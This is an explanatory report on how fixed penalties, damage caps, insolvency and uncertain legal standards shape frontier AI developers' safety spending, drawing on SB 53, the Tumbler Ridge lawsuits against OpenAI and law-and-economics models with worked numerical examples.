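# How Predictable Penalties and Uncertain Catastrophic Liability Affect AI Developers' Spending on Safety

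## What liability and penalties are supposed to do to a safety budget

Legal liability is a duty to pay for harm. Legislatures and courts use liability and fines to make companies take care when their products or activities could injure other people. For a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, taking care includes testing a model for dangerous capabilities and building safeguards against misuse. A firm's safety investment is the money and effort it puts into making harm less likely or less severe, which economists of accident law call care or precaution. How much a profit-seeking developer invests depends partly on what it stands to lose, which could be a known, limited penalty or open-ended damages that a court sets after a disaster.

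American developers already face both limited penalties and uncertain liability for catastrophes. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, imposes the penalties. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer owes up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required safety document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own safety framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the money, and can do so even if nobody was harmed.

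A federal court in California is hearing open-ended claims against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from survivors and relatives of victims of a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. An 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a school. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports that, according to the complaints, the company's automated system had flagged the shooter's account about eight months earlier, safety staff recommended telling the police, and company leaders overruled them. The families' April filings sought "unspecified financial damages" (CNN Newsource, 2026), but their American lawyer put the figure at more than US$1 billion, according to battlefordsNOW's *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

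The California sum is a civil penalty, an amount set by statute that a firm pays to the state for breaking a rule, whether or not the violation causes harm. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want damages, which go to the people who sue. Compensatory damages cover a victim's losses, such as medical bills, lost income or suffering. Punitive damages are added to punish the defendant or deter others. A liability cap is a legal maximum on what a firm must pay for a harm, however large the loss.

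A court also needs a ground for holding the firm responsible before it orders damages. Under negligence, a firm pays only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability reserved mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that frontier developers fall under negligence by default, because American tort law (the law of civil wrongs) imposes a general duty of reasonable care on everyone. Courts could conceivably class frontier development as abnormally dangerous and apply strict liability, but they rarely add activities to that category.

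### Size, predictability and trigger

A legislature can change the form of a sanction (fine or lawsuit), its size, or its certainty without changing the other two. The California penalty happens to be small and certain, and the Tumbler Ridge claims huge and uncertain, but other fines and lawsuits need not follow that pattern.

Size is how much the firm would lose. While SB 53 was before the legislature, its drafters cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. This reduced the penalty's size without changing how well a developer could predict it or what conduct would trigger it.

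Predictability is how well the firm can tell beforehand whether it will pay, and how much. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, the same deaths could cost OpenAI very different sums depending on where the cases are tried. The plaintiffs' law firm says Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000 (Unpublished, *Seven Tumbler Ridge families file lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). It also says that the largest punitive award in Canadian history is C$1.5 million, and that the estates of the murdered children cannot claim damages in British Columbia at all (CP24, *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI CEO Altman*, 2026). One of the firm's partners said the sums available in California are far larger than anything his clients could recover at home (Mach, *Broader remedies, no caps on damages*, 2026). He is a plaintiffs' lawyer describing his own case,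 but OpenAI's conduct is consistent with his view. In September the company asked the U.S. court to dismiss the suits so that they could be tried in British Columbia (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI's stated reasons were that the witnesses, the records and the relevant public policy are all there.

OpenAI may also owe nothing. In November it asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). A California judge has since ordered the release of the shooter's chat records (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*), but the size of any award remains just as uncertain.

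An uncertain threat of liability can be small even when the possible award is large. If a developer sees a 1% chance of having to pay a $1 billion award, its expected liability (the probability of paying multiplied by the amount) is $10 million. If a statute set a $500 million penalty for releasing a model without a particular test, and the state enforced it every time, that predictable penalty would be fifty times the developer's expected liability.

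The trigger is the event that makes the firm pay: breaking a rule, or causing harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues draw the line in roughly this way, separating penalties for ignoring a required practice from the damages that a court orders once someone is hurt. A developer can violate SB 53 with a late report that injures nobody. It can also comply with every line of the statute and still cause a catastrophe. The trigger matters because it determines which spending the threat rewards. A penalty for a missing document rewards producing the document, whereas damages reward anything that makes harm less likely or less severe, including precautions that no legislator thought of. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, makes this a main argument for liability: companies have reason to meet a prescriptive rule and little reason to exceed it. (Weil is an advocate here, having helped to design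 a strict-liability bill in Rhode Island.)

The triggers can overlap. Courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, so one lapse may bring both a penalty and a damages award. A rule-based trigger also does not guarantee a predictable bill. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in a single day, chiefly over safety claims that they call unfounded. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that, counting an earlier Florida suit, nine state courts will consider much the same allegations in parallel. OpenAI can hardly predict how they will all rule. Conversely, a legislature could make a harm-triggered bill quite easy to foresee by fixing a sum per death.

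### The basic accident model

Economists have a standard way to work out how the threat of liability affects spending. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) begins with an accident that would cause a loss of 100. With no care, the chance of an accident is 15%. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. Adding the cost of care to the expected loss gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best for society. Moving from no care to moderate care costs 3 and reduces the expected loss by 5, but moving to high care costs another 3 and reduces it by only 2. The best level of care therefore leaves a 10% chance of an accident, even though more spending could reduce it.

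The general version replaces the three options with a sliding scale. Let x be what the firm spends on safety, p(x) the chance of harm given that spending, and L what the firm would pay if the harm occurred. The firm picks x to make this sum as small as it can:

x + p(x)L

The second term is expected liability. More spending raises x and lowers p(x), and the firm keeps spending until the last dollar spent on safety reduces expected liability by exactly one dollar. If even the first dollar would reduce it by less than a dollar, the firm spends nothing on safety.

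Multiplying probability by amount assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a 10% chance of losing $100,000 the same as a certain loss of $10,000. As Shavell notes, a risk-averse party would fear the gamble more. The model also assumes that the firm knows at least roughly how much safety a dollar buys.

Society's sum is x + p(x)h, which differs from the firm's only in replacing L with h, the full harm to everyone. Under strict liability, a firm that pays in full has L equal to h, so the two sums are identical and the self-interested firm chooses the spending that is best for society. The court only has to measure the harm and order payment. It doesn't need to know which precautions were available, what they cost or whether they work, because the firm has every reason to find out. This all depends on the firm paying h. If a firm cannot pay the whole bill (economists call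 it judgment-proof), its L is smaller than h.

Negligence leads to the same spending for a different reason. Suppose the court sets the standard of reasonable care at the socially best level, x*. A firm that spends x* pays no damages, so its whole cost is x*. Spending more would waste money from the firm's point of view. Spending less would make it liable for the full harm, and its cost would then be x + p(x)h, which is at least x* + p(x*)h and therefore more than x*. In Shavell's example, with moderate care as the standard, no care costs the injurer 15, moderate care 3 and high care 6. The injurer takes moderate care because doing so eliminates liability, whereas under strict liability it only reduces it.

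The equivalence depends on the court, which under negligence has the difficult job of working out the best level of care and observing what the firm did. The firm has no legal reason to take precautions that the court leaves out of its standard. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which no court could establish afterwards. He makes the same point about research and development, which is closer to the situation of an AI company. Weil gives the example of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making in so heavy a vehicle. He expects courts to treat AI companies similarly, checking whether they used well-established safety techniques but not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all. This is a forecast, since there is little if any case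 law on general-purpose models, but it seems plausible. If he is right, negligence will do least to encourage the safety work that is newest and hardest to judge, which may be a large share of what matters in frontier AI.

### A worked example

An invented developer makes the sizes easier to see. Suppose that its models could cause one catastrophe, with harm of $100 billion, and that the chance of this in any year is

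p(x) = 0.01·e^(−x/50)

with x in millions of dollars a year. With no safety spending the risk is 1% a year. Each further $50 million removes about 63% of whatever risk remains, so the early money does far more than the later money. Nobody knows the true curve for any real developer, and these numbers are chosen for convenience. Under strict liability with full payment, the firm's yearly position is as follows.

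| Safety spending ($ million) | Yearly risk | Expected liability ($ million) | Total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 0.37% | 368 | 418 |
| 100 | 0.14% | 135 | 235 |
| 150 | 0.05% | 50 | 200 |
| 200 | 0.02% | 18 | 218 |

The firm does best by spending about $150 million on safety, which cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.05%. Because the firm pays for the whole harm, this amount is also best for society. Raising spending to $200 million would cost another $50 million but reduce expected harm by only about $32 million.

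The same calculation works for any L. On this curve, one more million dollars of safety removes about a fiftieth of the remaining expected liability, so it pays for itself only while more than $50 million of expected liability remains. Setting p(x)L equal to 50 and solving for x gives the firm's spending, with L in millions and above 5,000:

x = 50·ln(L/5,000)

For L of 100,000, or $100 billion, this is 50 times the natural logarithm of 20, which is the $150 million in the table. Because the formula is logarithmic, doubling the threat adds about $35 million a year to the safety budget, whether from $10 billion to $20 billion or from $50 billion to $100 billion.

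Under negligence, with the standard at $150 million, the developer also spends $150 million a year. If it spent $1 million less, its yearly cost would jump to about $200 million, because it would again be liable for all the expected harm. Under strict liability the developer pays for the $50 million a year of expected harm that remains after safety spending, but under negligence the public bears it and the developer can ignore it. Suppose its AI business earned $170 million a year before safety costs. Under negligence it would carry on, because it would still earn $20 million after safety spending. Under strict liability it would face costs of $200 million and close, which is the right result in this model because the expected harm exceeds that $20 million. Shavell calls the excess activity under negligence the problem of activity levels. A careful firm that never pays for accidents will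 do too much of whatever causes them.

If L is $5 billion or less, the developer spends nothing on safety. At exactly $5 billion, expected liability before any safety spending is $50 million, and the first million dollars of safety only just pays for itself; at any lower L, it loses money. If the invented developer could lose at most $1 billion over its catastrophe, the amount that the Tumbler Ridge families' lawyer mentioned, its first million dollars of safety would save it only $200,000, and a firm that cared only about profit would not spend it.

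## How legal caps and insolvency limit what a developer stands to lose

In the accident model, a legal cap and a shortage of money can both reduce L, the amount the firm would pay after the harm. If a statute caps damages at $10 billion, L cannot be more than that. The same is true if the firm has only $10 billion to pay with, even if a court orders more. The firm's effective limit is the smaller of its legal cap and what it can pay, or just what it can pay if no statute caps damages.

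The hypothetical developer in the previous section could cause a $100 billion catastrophe, and it spent about $150 million a year on safety when it expected to pay for all the damage. If it can lose at most $10 billion, it spends 50·ln(10,000/5,000), or about $35 million a year, and the yearly risk of a catastrophe rises from 0.05% to 0.5%. Other limits give the following results under strict liability.

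| Effective limit ($ billion) | Safety spending ($ million a year) | Yearly risk | Expected harm the developer does not pay for ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1% | 950 |
| 10 | 35 | 0.5% | 450 |
| 20 | 69 | 0.25% | 200 |
| 50 | 115 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 100 | 150 | 0.05% | 0 |

On this curve, halving the effective limit doubles the risk, as long as the limit stays above $5 billion. Compared with full liability, the $10 billion limit saves the developer about $115 million a year in safety spending but adds $450 million a year to expected harm.

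A legal cap affects a developer's safety spending only if it is lower than the amount the developer can pay, so caps matter most for the firms with the most money. Raising a cap from $10 billion to $50 billion does nothing to a developer that can pay only $10 billion. A new cap of $20 billion doesn't affect that developer either, but it cuts safety spending from $150 million to $69 million at a developer that could have paid the full $100 billion.

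### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis of judgment-proof firms, which cannot pay everything they owe. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings a $100,000 judgment the same as one that brings a $30,000 judgment, because they lose $30,000 either way.

A limit on what firms can lose weakens their incentive to take care and also encourages them to take up dangerous activities that they should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Similarly, the hypothetical AI developer, which earns $170 million a year before safety costs, closes under full strict liability but stays open when its liability is effectively limited to $10 billion. Under that limit, safety and expected liability together cost it only $85 million a year.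 It earns the remaining $85 million, while its models cause $500 million a year in expected harm.

Shavell finds that under strict liability, a firm with very few assets takes no care, and above some level of assets, care rises with wealth. Negligence works better, because a firm that could not cover the whole loss may still find it worth paying to escape liability altogether. In the running example, meeting the standard costs $150 million a year. A developer with an effective limit above about $37 billion will pay that, because spending less and accepting liability would cost it more. Under strict liability, the same developer would spend only about $100 million. Below $37 billion, the advantage of negligence disappears abruptly. A developer that can lose only $10 billion spends $35 million on safety, as it would under strict liability, because that spending plus its expected liability comes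 to $85 million, less than the $150 million needed to meet the standard.

All this assumes that the court sets the right standard and can tell whether the firm met it. Shavell also notes that a judgment-proof firm has less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses it would never bear. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines the rules legislatures use in response.

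### Can a firm with few assets be too careful?

Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, pointed out that the risk of bankruptcy can also encourage a firm to spend more on safety. If an accident would take everything the firm has, it would lose any money it had saved by spending less on safety, so it bears the full cost of safety only if no accident happens.

Suppose a firm has 90, an accident would cause a loss of 100, and a precaution costing 10 lowers the chance of an accident from 50% to 41%. The precaution costs society more than it saves, since it prevents only 9 of expected loss. Without it, the firm keeps its 90 half the time, an average of 45. With it, the firm keeps 80 in 59% of cases, an average of just over 47. The firm therefore buys the precaution and takes more care than is best for society.

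van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, argue that Beard's result depends on owners behaving irrationally. Owners who expect an accident to ruin the firm have no reason to leave spare money in it. They would pay it to themselves as dividends, and each dollar of safety would then cost them a full dollar again. In the example, an owner who withdrew the 10 instead of buying the precaution would end up with 50 on average. They also show that the result depends on firms fixing their level of care for some period at a time, and that it fades as the period gets shorter.

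The dispute over dividends hardly matters for rare disasters, because the discount Beard identified equals the probability of the accident. At a 1% risk, each dollar of safety spending costs the firm 99 cents. If the hypothetical developer has $10 billion in assets, the discount adds less than $100,000 to its yearly safety budget of $35 million. Drawing on Shavell's later work, Trout (2025) also concludes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the effect would not offset the judgment-proof problem for catastrophic risks.

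Trout also cites a 2006 paper by Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, for the point that excess care arises only with precautions that make an accident less likely, not with those that make it less severe. Suppose the developer in the running example could reduce the harm from a catastrophe from $100 billion to $50 billion by restricting who can use a model or by preparing to shut it down quickly. The public would be $50 billion better off, but a developer with $10 billion would lose all of it either way. Reducing the harm would save the developer money only if it brought the harm below $10 billion. This problem remains even when the disaster is rare, and it is probably significant in AI, where much practical safety work consists of containing failures.

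In the models so far, a firm can lose only what it owns today. Evans and Gilpatric (2017), in *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress*, also count the future profits that owners give up if the firm fails. Suppose the developer has $10 billion in assets and its owners expect future profits worth another $40 billion. A court could collect only $10 billion, but the owners would lose $50 billion. On the running example's curve, this larger loss raises the amount worth spending on safety from $35 million to $115 million a year.

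But a firm can also fail because it runs out of money, and safety spending makes this more likely. Suppose each extra million dollars of safety spending raises the developer's chance of commercial failure by one in ten thousand. With $50 billion at stake, each million spent adds $5 million in expected losses, and the best safety budget falls to about $26 million. That is less than the developer would spend if it ignored its future profits. According to Trout, Evans and Gilpatric find both patterns. Care can exceed the efficient level when liability is the main threat to a firm's survival, but it falls below even what the simple judgment-proof model predicts when the main threat is poor profits.

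For a start-up that loses money and faces a yearly catastrophe risk well below 1%, commercial failure is probably the bigger threat, so the pessimistic result looks more relevant. That prediction is tentative because the model assumes that profits cluster around one typical outcome. Evans and Gilpatric acknowledge that a firm launching a major new product may instead face either great success or failure. In that case, the firm's level of care can rise and fall irregularly as its assets grow.

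### Evidence from hazardous industries

Companies can also arrange to have little to lose. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Life Sciences contaminated its plant and discharged Kepone into the James River. According to Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million when the company was worth $32, and the company never paid the fine.

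Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) examined whether large companies across the American economy were moving hazardous work elsewhere. They studied hazards such as workplace carcinogens, which cause large damages and diseases that appear long after exposure, giving a company time to move the work. Their regression covers the entry of small firms into US industries between 1967 and 1980, a period when liability rules changed. According to van ’t Veld and colleagues, the study found that small firms entered at a markedly higher rate in industries where workers were more often exposed to proven or suspected carcinogens. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that large companies were divesting their most hazardous tasks.

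The small firms that appear in the data were not necessarily spun off by large ones. Van ’t Veld and colleagues suggest that small firms may also enter because liability gives them a cost advantage, since they can escape large bills through bankruptcy. They regard this as a complement to the original explanation, and cite a 1992 study of the same data that found more direct evidence of large firms breaking up. Later work on pollution is less clear. Alberini and Austin compared toxic spills across US states from 1987 to 1995 and found signs that riskier processes moved to smaller firms under strict liability, but the abstract of another version of their paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, adds that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown.

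Oil shipping is a popular example, but it is weaker than it looks. Van 't Veld and colleagues report that single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. They link this rise to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which greatly increased liability for spills. But most of that period came before the Act, so the Act can't explain the whole rise.

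The best evidence on safety investment itself comes from *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020), which uses a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*. The case concerned who pays to clean up toxic sites under the federal Superfund law when a subsidiary is insolvent. Before the decision, federal courts in some parts of the country held a parent company liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere already protected parents more strongly. The Supreme Court extended strong protection nationwide, making a parent liable only if it had abused the corporate form or had run the polluting facility itself.

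Akey and Appel compared plants in the regions where protection increased with plants in the regions where it was already strong. Their data run from 1994 to 2003 and cover 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They also compared plants with the same parent and plants using the same chemicals, which helps rule out other explanations. In the five years after the decision, the newly protected plants released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. Their investment in cleaner production processes fell by 15–17%, while output and employment did not measurably change. The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries closer to insolvency, where a parent's protection is worth most.

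This fits Shavell's theory closely, since the companies cut precautions where their liabilities were most likely to go unpaid. The percentages do not apply to AI, because ground pollution is routine and gradual, other environmental rules still applied to the plants, and the decision changed only one part of a parent's liability.

### Could frontier developers pay?

Trout asks whether AI companies could survive a $20 billion bill. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, not because he expects a catastrophe to cost that much. Using figures from mid-2025, he finds that Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could each pay, since each had assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

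Many start-ups probably could not have paid. Their value lay mostly in algorithms, brands and staff, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. The staff could also leave for a competitor, since California does not enforce non-compete agreements. Trout was less sure about the largest start-ups. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in March 2025 but had reportedly lost $5 billion the year before, so its survival would have depended on whether investors put in more money or rushed to get out. He thought Anthropic might raise the money too.

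Trout expected the start-ups' position to be volatile. They would probably end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all, and the largest liability they could survive would keep changing.

A developer's valuation is what investors would pay for its future profits, so the company can turn it into cash for victims only if investors still believe in those profits after the disaster. In van 't Veld and colleagues' model, shareholders pay for an accident only if the bill is smaller than the value of the firm, and otherwise they let it go bankrupt. If a catastrophe reduced a developer's value from $300 billion to $15 billion, victims could hope to collect about $15 billion.

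The shareholders would nevertheless have lost $285 billion before any court ruled. If they expect this, they have a strong reason to avoid the catastrophe, though very little of that reason comes from the law. The reason is weaker if a disaster would lower the value of every AI company regardless of who caused it, or if the high valuation depends on staying ahead of competitors. A start-up's valuation may therefore be a better measure of what its owners fear losing than of what victims would recover. Alphabet's advertising and cloud businesses, by contrast, would presumably keep earning money after an AI disaster, and victims could collect court-ordered damages from those earnings.

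Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that no AI company could cover a sufficiently large catastrophe alone. He compares the possible harm with Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A giant such as Alphabet might well be able to pay for a disaster on Katrina's scale, but a company worth $3 trillion could pay less than a fifth of the pandemic figure, even if it kept all of that value. Trout and Friedman disagree less than they seem to, because they are considering losses of very different sizes.

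A very large developer could also try to put its riskiest work in a separate subsidiary, as the chemical companies did. *Bestfoods* suggests that this would protect the parent less if the parent's own staff ran the work, but the Court was interpreting the Superfund law, so its ruling would not settle an AI lawsuit.

Trout concludes that other problems, such as the race for market share, distort safety spending more than inability to pay does. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but this conclusion weakens a standard argument for compulsory insurance, and he says it surprised him. Part of his case is a thought experiment in which OpenAI and xAI have to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk, who run the companies, would act much differently. He may be right, but a small change in behavior can still greatly reduce the risk.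 In the running example, raising the effective limit from $10 billion to $20 billion adds only about $35 million a year to safety spending, which is little for a company that spends billions on research, yet it halves the chance of a catastrophe.

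## How uncertainty about rules and awards changes spending

The calculations so far assume that the developer knows what standard of care a court will apply, how much the court will award and how likely a catastrophe is. Real developers know these things only roughly, if at all. This uncertainty can raise or lower a developer's safety spending, depending on what it is unsure about and whether it could go bankrupt.

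### Unclear legal standards

Under a negligence rule, the developer in the running example spends $150 million a year because it knows this amount will protect it from liability. Real courts rarely announce a figure in advance. They ask whether the firm took "reasonable" care, and the firm learns what counted as reasonable only after the disaster.

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, show that uncertainty about the legal standard gives a firm two opposing incentives. A court might excuse even a fairly careless firm, so the firm doesn't expect to pay for all the harm it causes and has less reason to prevent it. But each extra dollar spent on care improves the firm's chances of escaping liability, which is a reason to spend more.

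Let q(x) be the chance that a court finds safety spending of x inadequate and makes the firm pay for the full harm, h. The firm then minimizes

x + q(x)p(x)h

At the socially best level, x*, another dollar of safety prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. The firm saves that dollar only if the court would have found it negligent, so on average it saves q(x*). The extra dollar also lowers the chance of a negligence finding by some amount r. This saves the firm r times p(x*)h, the expected harm that remains at x*. The firm therefore spends more than x* if

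q(x*) + r·p(x*)h > 1

and less than x* if the left side is below 1.

In the running example, $50 million a year of expected harm remains when the developer spends $150 million. Suppose the court is equally likely to set the standard anywhere between $130 million and $170 million. A developer spending $150 million then has an even chance of losing in court, so spending another $1 million on safety saves it $500,000 by reducing expected harm. The same $1 million also lowers its chance of losing by 2.5 percentage points, which saves it 2.5 percent of $50 million, or $1.25 million. Because the total saving of $1.75 million exceeds the $1 million spent, the developer raises its spending, stopping at about $165 million.

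If the standard could instead fall anywhere between $50 million and $250 million, spending another $1 million lowers the chance of losing by only half a percentage point, which is worth $250,000. The total gain is $750,000, less than the $1 million spent, so the developer cuts spending to about $139 million.

| Where the court might set the standard ($ million a year) | Safety spending ($ million a year) |
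|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 150 |
| 140 to 160 | 160 |
| 130 to 170 | 165 |
| 100 to 200 | 150 |
| 50 to 250 | 139 |
| 0 to 300 | 133 |

The developer spends too much when uncertainty is mild and too little when it is wide. Economists usually trace this result to the journal version of the argument, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986). In every row of the table, the court gets the standard right on average. Calfee and Craswell showed that even unbiased errors affect behavior, which some earlier writers had thought only biased errors would do.

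The incentive to over-comply depends on how much expected harm remains after reasonable care, because a firm found to have taken reasonable care avoids liability for that harm. Calfee and Craswell find that firms are most likely to under-comply when the best level of care removes almost all the risk. If only $10 million of expected harm remained at the best level, instead of $50 million, the developer facing a range of $130 million to $170 million would gain only $750,000 from its next $1 million of safety spending, so it would spend too little.

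The result also depends on a developer paying for the whole catastrophe when it falls just short of the standard. If a court instead charged it only for the additional harm its carelessness caused, a slight shortfall would cost almost nothing, so the developer would have no reason to leave a safety margin. Calfee and Craswell prove that under this rule an uncertain standard can only lead to too little care. In the $130 million to $170 million case, spending falls from $165 million to about $138 million.

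When courts know exactly what would have happened with proper care, they often hold a careless party liable only for the additional harm its carelessness caused. When they know only that carelessness made an accident more likely, they sometimes hold the party liable for all of the harm. An AI catastrophe would probably be the second kind of case, since nobody could say whether another $20 million of testing would have prevented it.

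Companies often say they want clear rules, but we can infer little from this about how uncertainty affects their safety budgets. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, point out that a firm facing greater uncertainty may change its compliance effort only slightly while losing much more in profit. When the standard could fall anywhere from $100 million to $200 million, the developer spends the same $150 million as it would under a clear standard, but it also expects to pay $25 million a year in damages. So it would be better off with any clear standard below $175 million, including many that are stricter than the best one. This fits Baker and Raskolnikov's observation that large, well-advised corporations will accept less favorable rules as long as the rules are clear.

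### Unpredictable awards

Now suppose the developer is strictly liable, so it knows it will have to pay but not how much. If it is risk-neutral and can pay any award, its spending depends only on the average award. If the award is known to be $8 billion, the developer spends 50·ln(8,000/5,000), or about $23.5 million a year. An even chance of paying nothing or $16 billion has the same average, so it leads to the same spending.

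A developer with only $10 billion of assets could pay the certain $8 billion in full, so it would still spend $23.5 million on safety. But if the court awarded $16 billion, the developer would pay $10 billion and go bankrupt. With an even chance of owing nothing or $16 billion, it would therefore expect to pay only $5 billion, which on this curve is too little to justify any safety spending.

Spreading out the awards lowers the expected payment because the developer saves the full difference when the award is low but can't pay the full amount when it is high. The spread makes no difference if the developer can pay either award in full, so an even chance of $6 billion or $10 billion has the same effect as a certain $8 billion. Spreading out the awards can greatly weaken deterrence even when the average award far exceeds the developer's assets. A certain award of $20 billion would cost this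 developer everything it has and lead it to spend $35 million a year on safety, but an even chance of no award or $40 billion would lead it to spend nothing.

For a risk-neutral firm, making awards less predictable without changing their average can never increase safety spending, and it reduces spending if some of the awards would bankrupt the firm. Awards would have to be enormous to have this effect at a company like Alphabet, but much smaller ones could have it at a start-up. The Tumbler Ridge families could recover far more in California than in British Columbia, but if OpenAI can pay either sum, uncertainty about where the trial will be held affects its incentives only through the average award.

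A risk-averse firm would fear the spread of possible outcomes itself and might spend more on safety because of it. Calfee and Craswell likewise find that risk aversion strengthens the incentive to over-comply with an unclear standard. Trout treats firms as typically risk-neutral, the usual assumption for companies with diversified shareholders. That assumption is less convincing for a founder whose wealth is mostly in one company, or for a manager who would lose a job and a reputation.

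### Unknown risks

The developer may not know the probability of a catastrophe either. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate it from, and experts disagree about it. Many people dislike a gamble more when they don't know the odds, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion.

The standard demonstration, which the economist Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961, uses an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are yellow, and the other sixty are red or blue in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn at random is yellow than if it is blue, which suggests they think blue is less likely. But most would also rather win $100 if the ball is blue or red than if it is yellow or red, which suggests they think blue is more likely than yellow. No single estimate of the number of blue balls fits both choices, but in both cases people chose the bet whose odds they knew.

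An ambiguity-averse developer gives extra weight to the worst estimate of the risk. Suppose that experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe, before any safety spending, between zero and 2%. Under strict liability, a developer that uses the midpoint, 1%, spends $150 million, as before. One that plans for the worst estimate, 2%, spends 50·ln(40), or about $184 million. A developer that thinks the risk is below 0.05%, as the most optimistic experts do, spends nothing.

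In this example, pessimism adds at most $34 million to the safety budget, while optimism can remove all $150 million. The figures depend on the invented curve, but the asymmetry should hold wherever early safety spending is much more productive than later spending. Society can therefore lose more when developers dismiss the risk than it can gain when they exaggerate it.

Pessimism doesn't always increase spending on safety. A developer that plans only for the worst case would not buy a new safeguard that might not work at all, because in the worst case it pays for the safeguard and has the catastrophe anyway. This matters in frontier AI because the value of many safety techniques is as uncertain as the danger.

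People can also treat a very rare disaster as if it were impossible. Trout thinks AI developers are especially prone to underestimating catastrophes, because the industry is young and has many venture-backed start-ups with overconfident founders. He also mentions availability bias, which means judging an event's likelihood by how easily examples come to mind. No frontier developer can remember an AI catastrophe, so this bias would make one seem less likely than it is. However, research on gambling suggests that people often avoid small chances of very large losses, which may help to explain public concern about nuclear accidents. Which tendency is stronger probably varies by company. A penalty for skipping a required test would still deter a manager who treats the probability of a catastrophe as zero, but a larger award would not.

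### Laboratory experiments

Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, tested whether uncertain punishment deters people more than certain punishment with the same average. They had 44 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem play 27 rounds. Each student started each round with 40 shekels (about $8) and could stop there or take another 30 shekels and risk "being caught and required to pay a fine". The students received real money according to their choices in two rounds that the computer picked at random.

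The experimenters varied what the students knew about the fine and the chance of being caught. In some rounds, for instance, a student knew that there was a 10% chance of a 60-shekel fine. In others, a coin toss decided whether the chance was 5% or 15%, or whether the fine was 50 or 70 shekels. In the most uncertain rounds, the students knew the two possibilities but not how likely each one was. Taking the money always had the higher average payoff, so a risk-neutral student would have taken it every time. The results below show how often the students took it.

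| Chance of being caught | Fine known | Fine set by coin toss | Fine of unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 56% | 40% | 37% |
| Set by coin toss | 45% | 33% | 29% |
| Of unknown odds | 39% | 33% | 23% |

The students took the money less than half as often when the fine and the chance of being caught were set by unknown odds as when they knew both. Most of that drop came from making the two uncertain at all. The further difference between coin-toss odds and unknown odds was only marginally significant, so the experiment is fairly weak evidence for ambiguity aversion itself.

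The effect of the coin toss on the chance of being caught is harder to explain. An even chance of 5% or 15% is the same as a 10% chance, and the fine is no larger, so even a risk-averse person should see no difference, but the students did. Uncertainty about the fine also had the opposite effect from what Harel had predicted in earlier work. He had expected people to prefer uncertain punishments because they often gamble to avoid a sure loss. Baker and colleagues suggest that the students saw the whole choice as a chance to gain money, and people tend to be cautious about gains.

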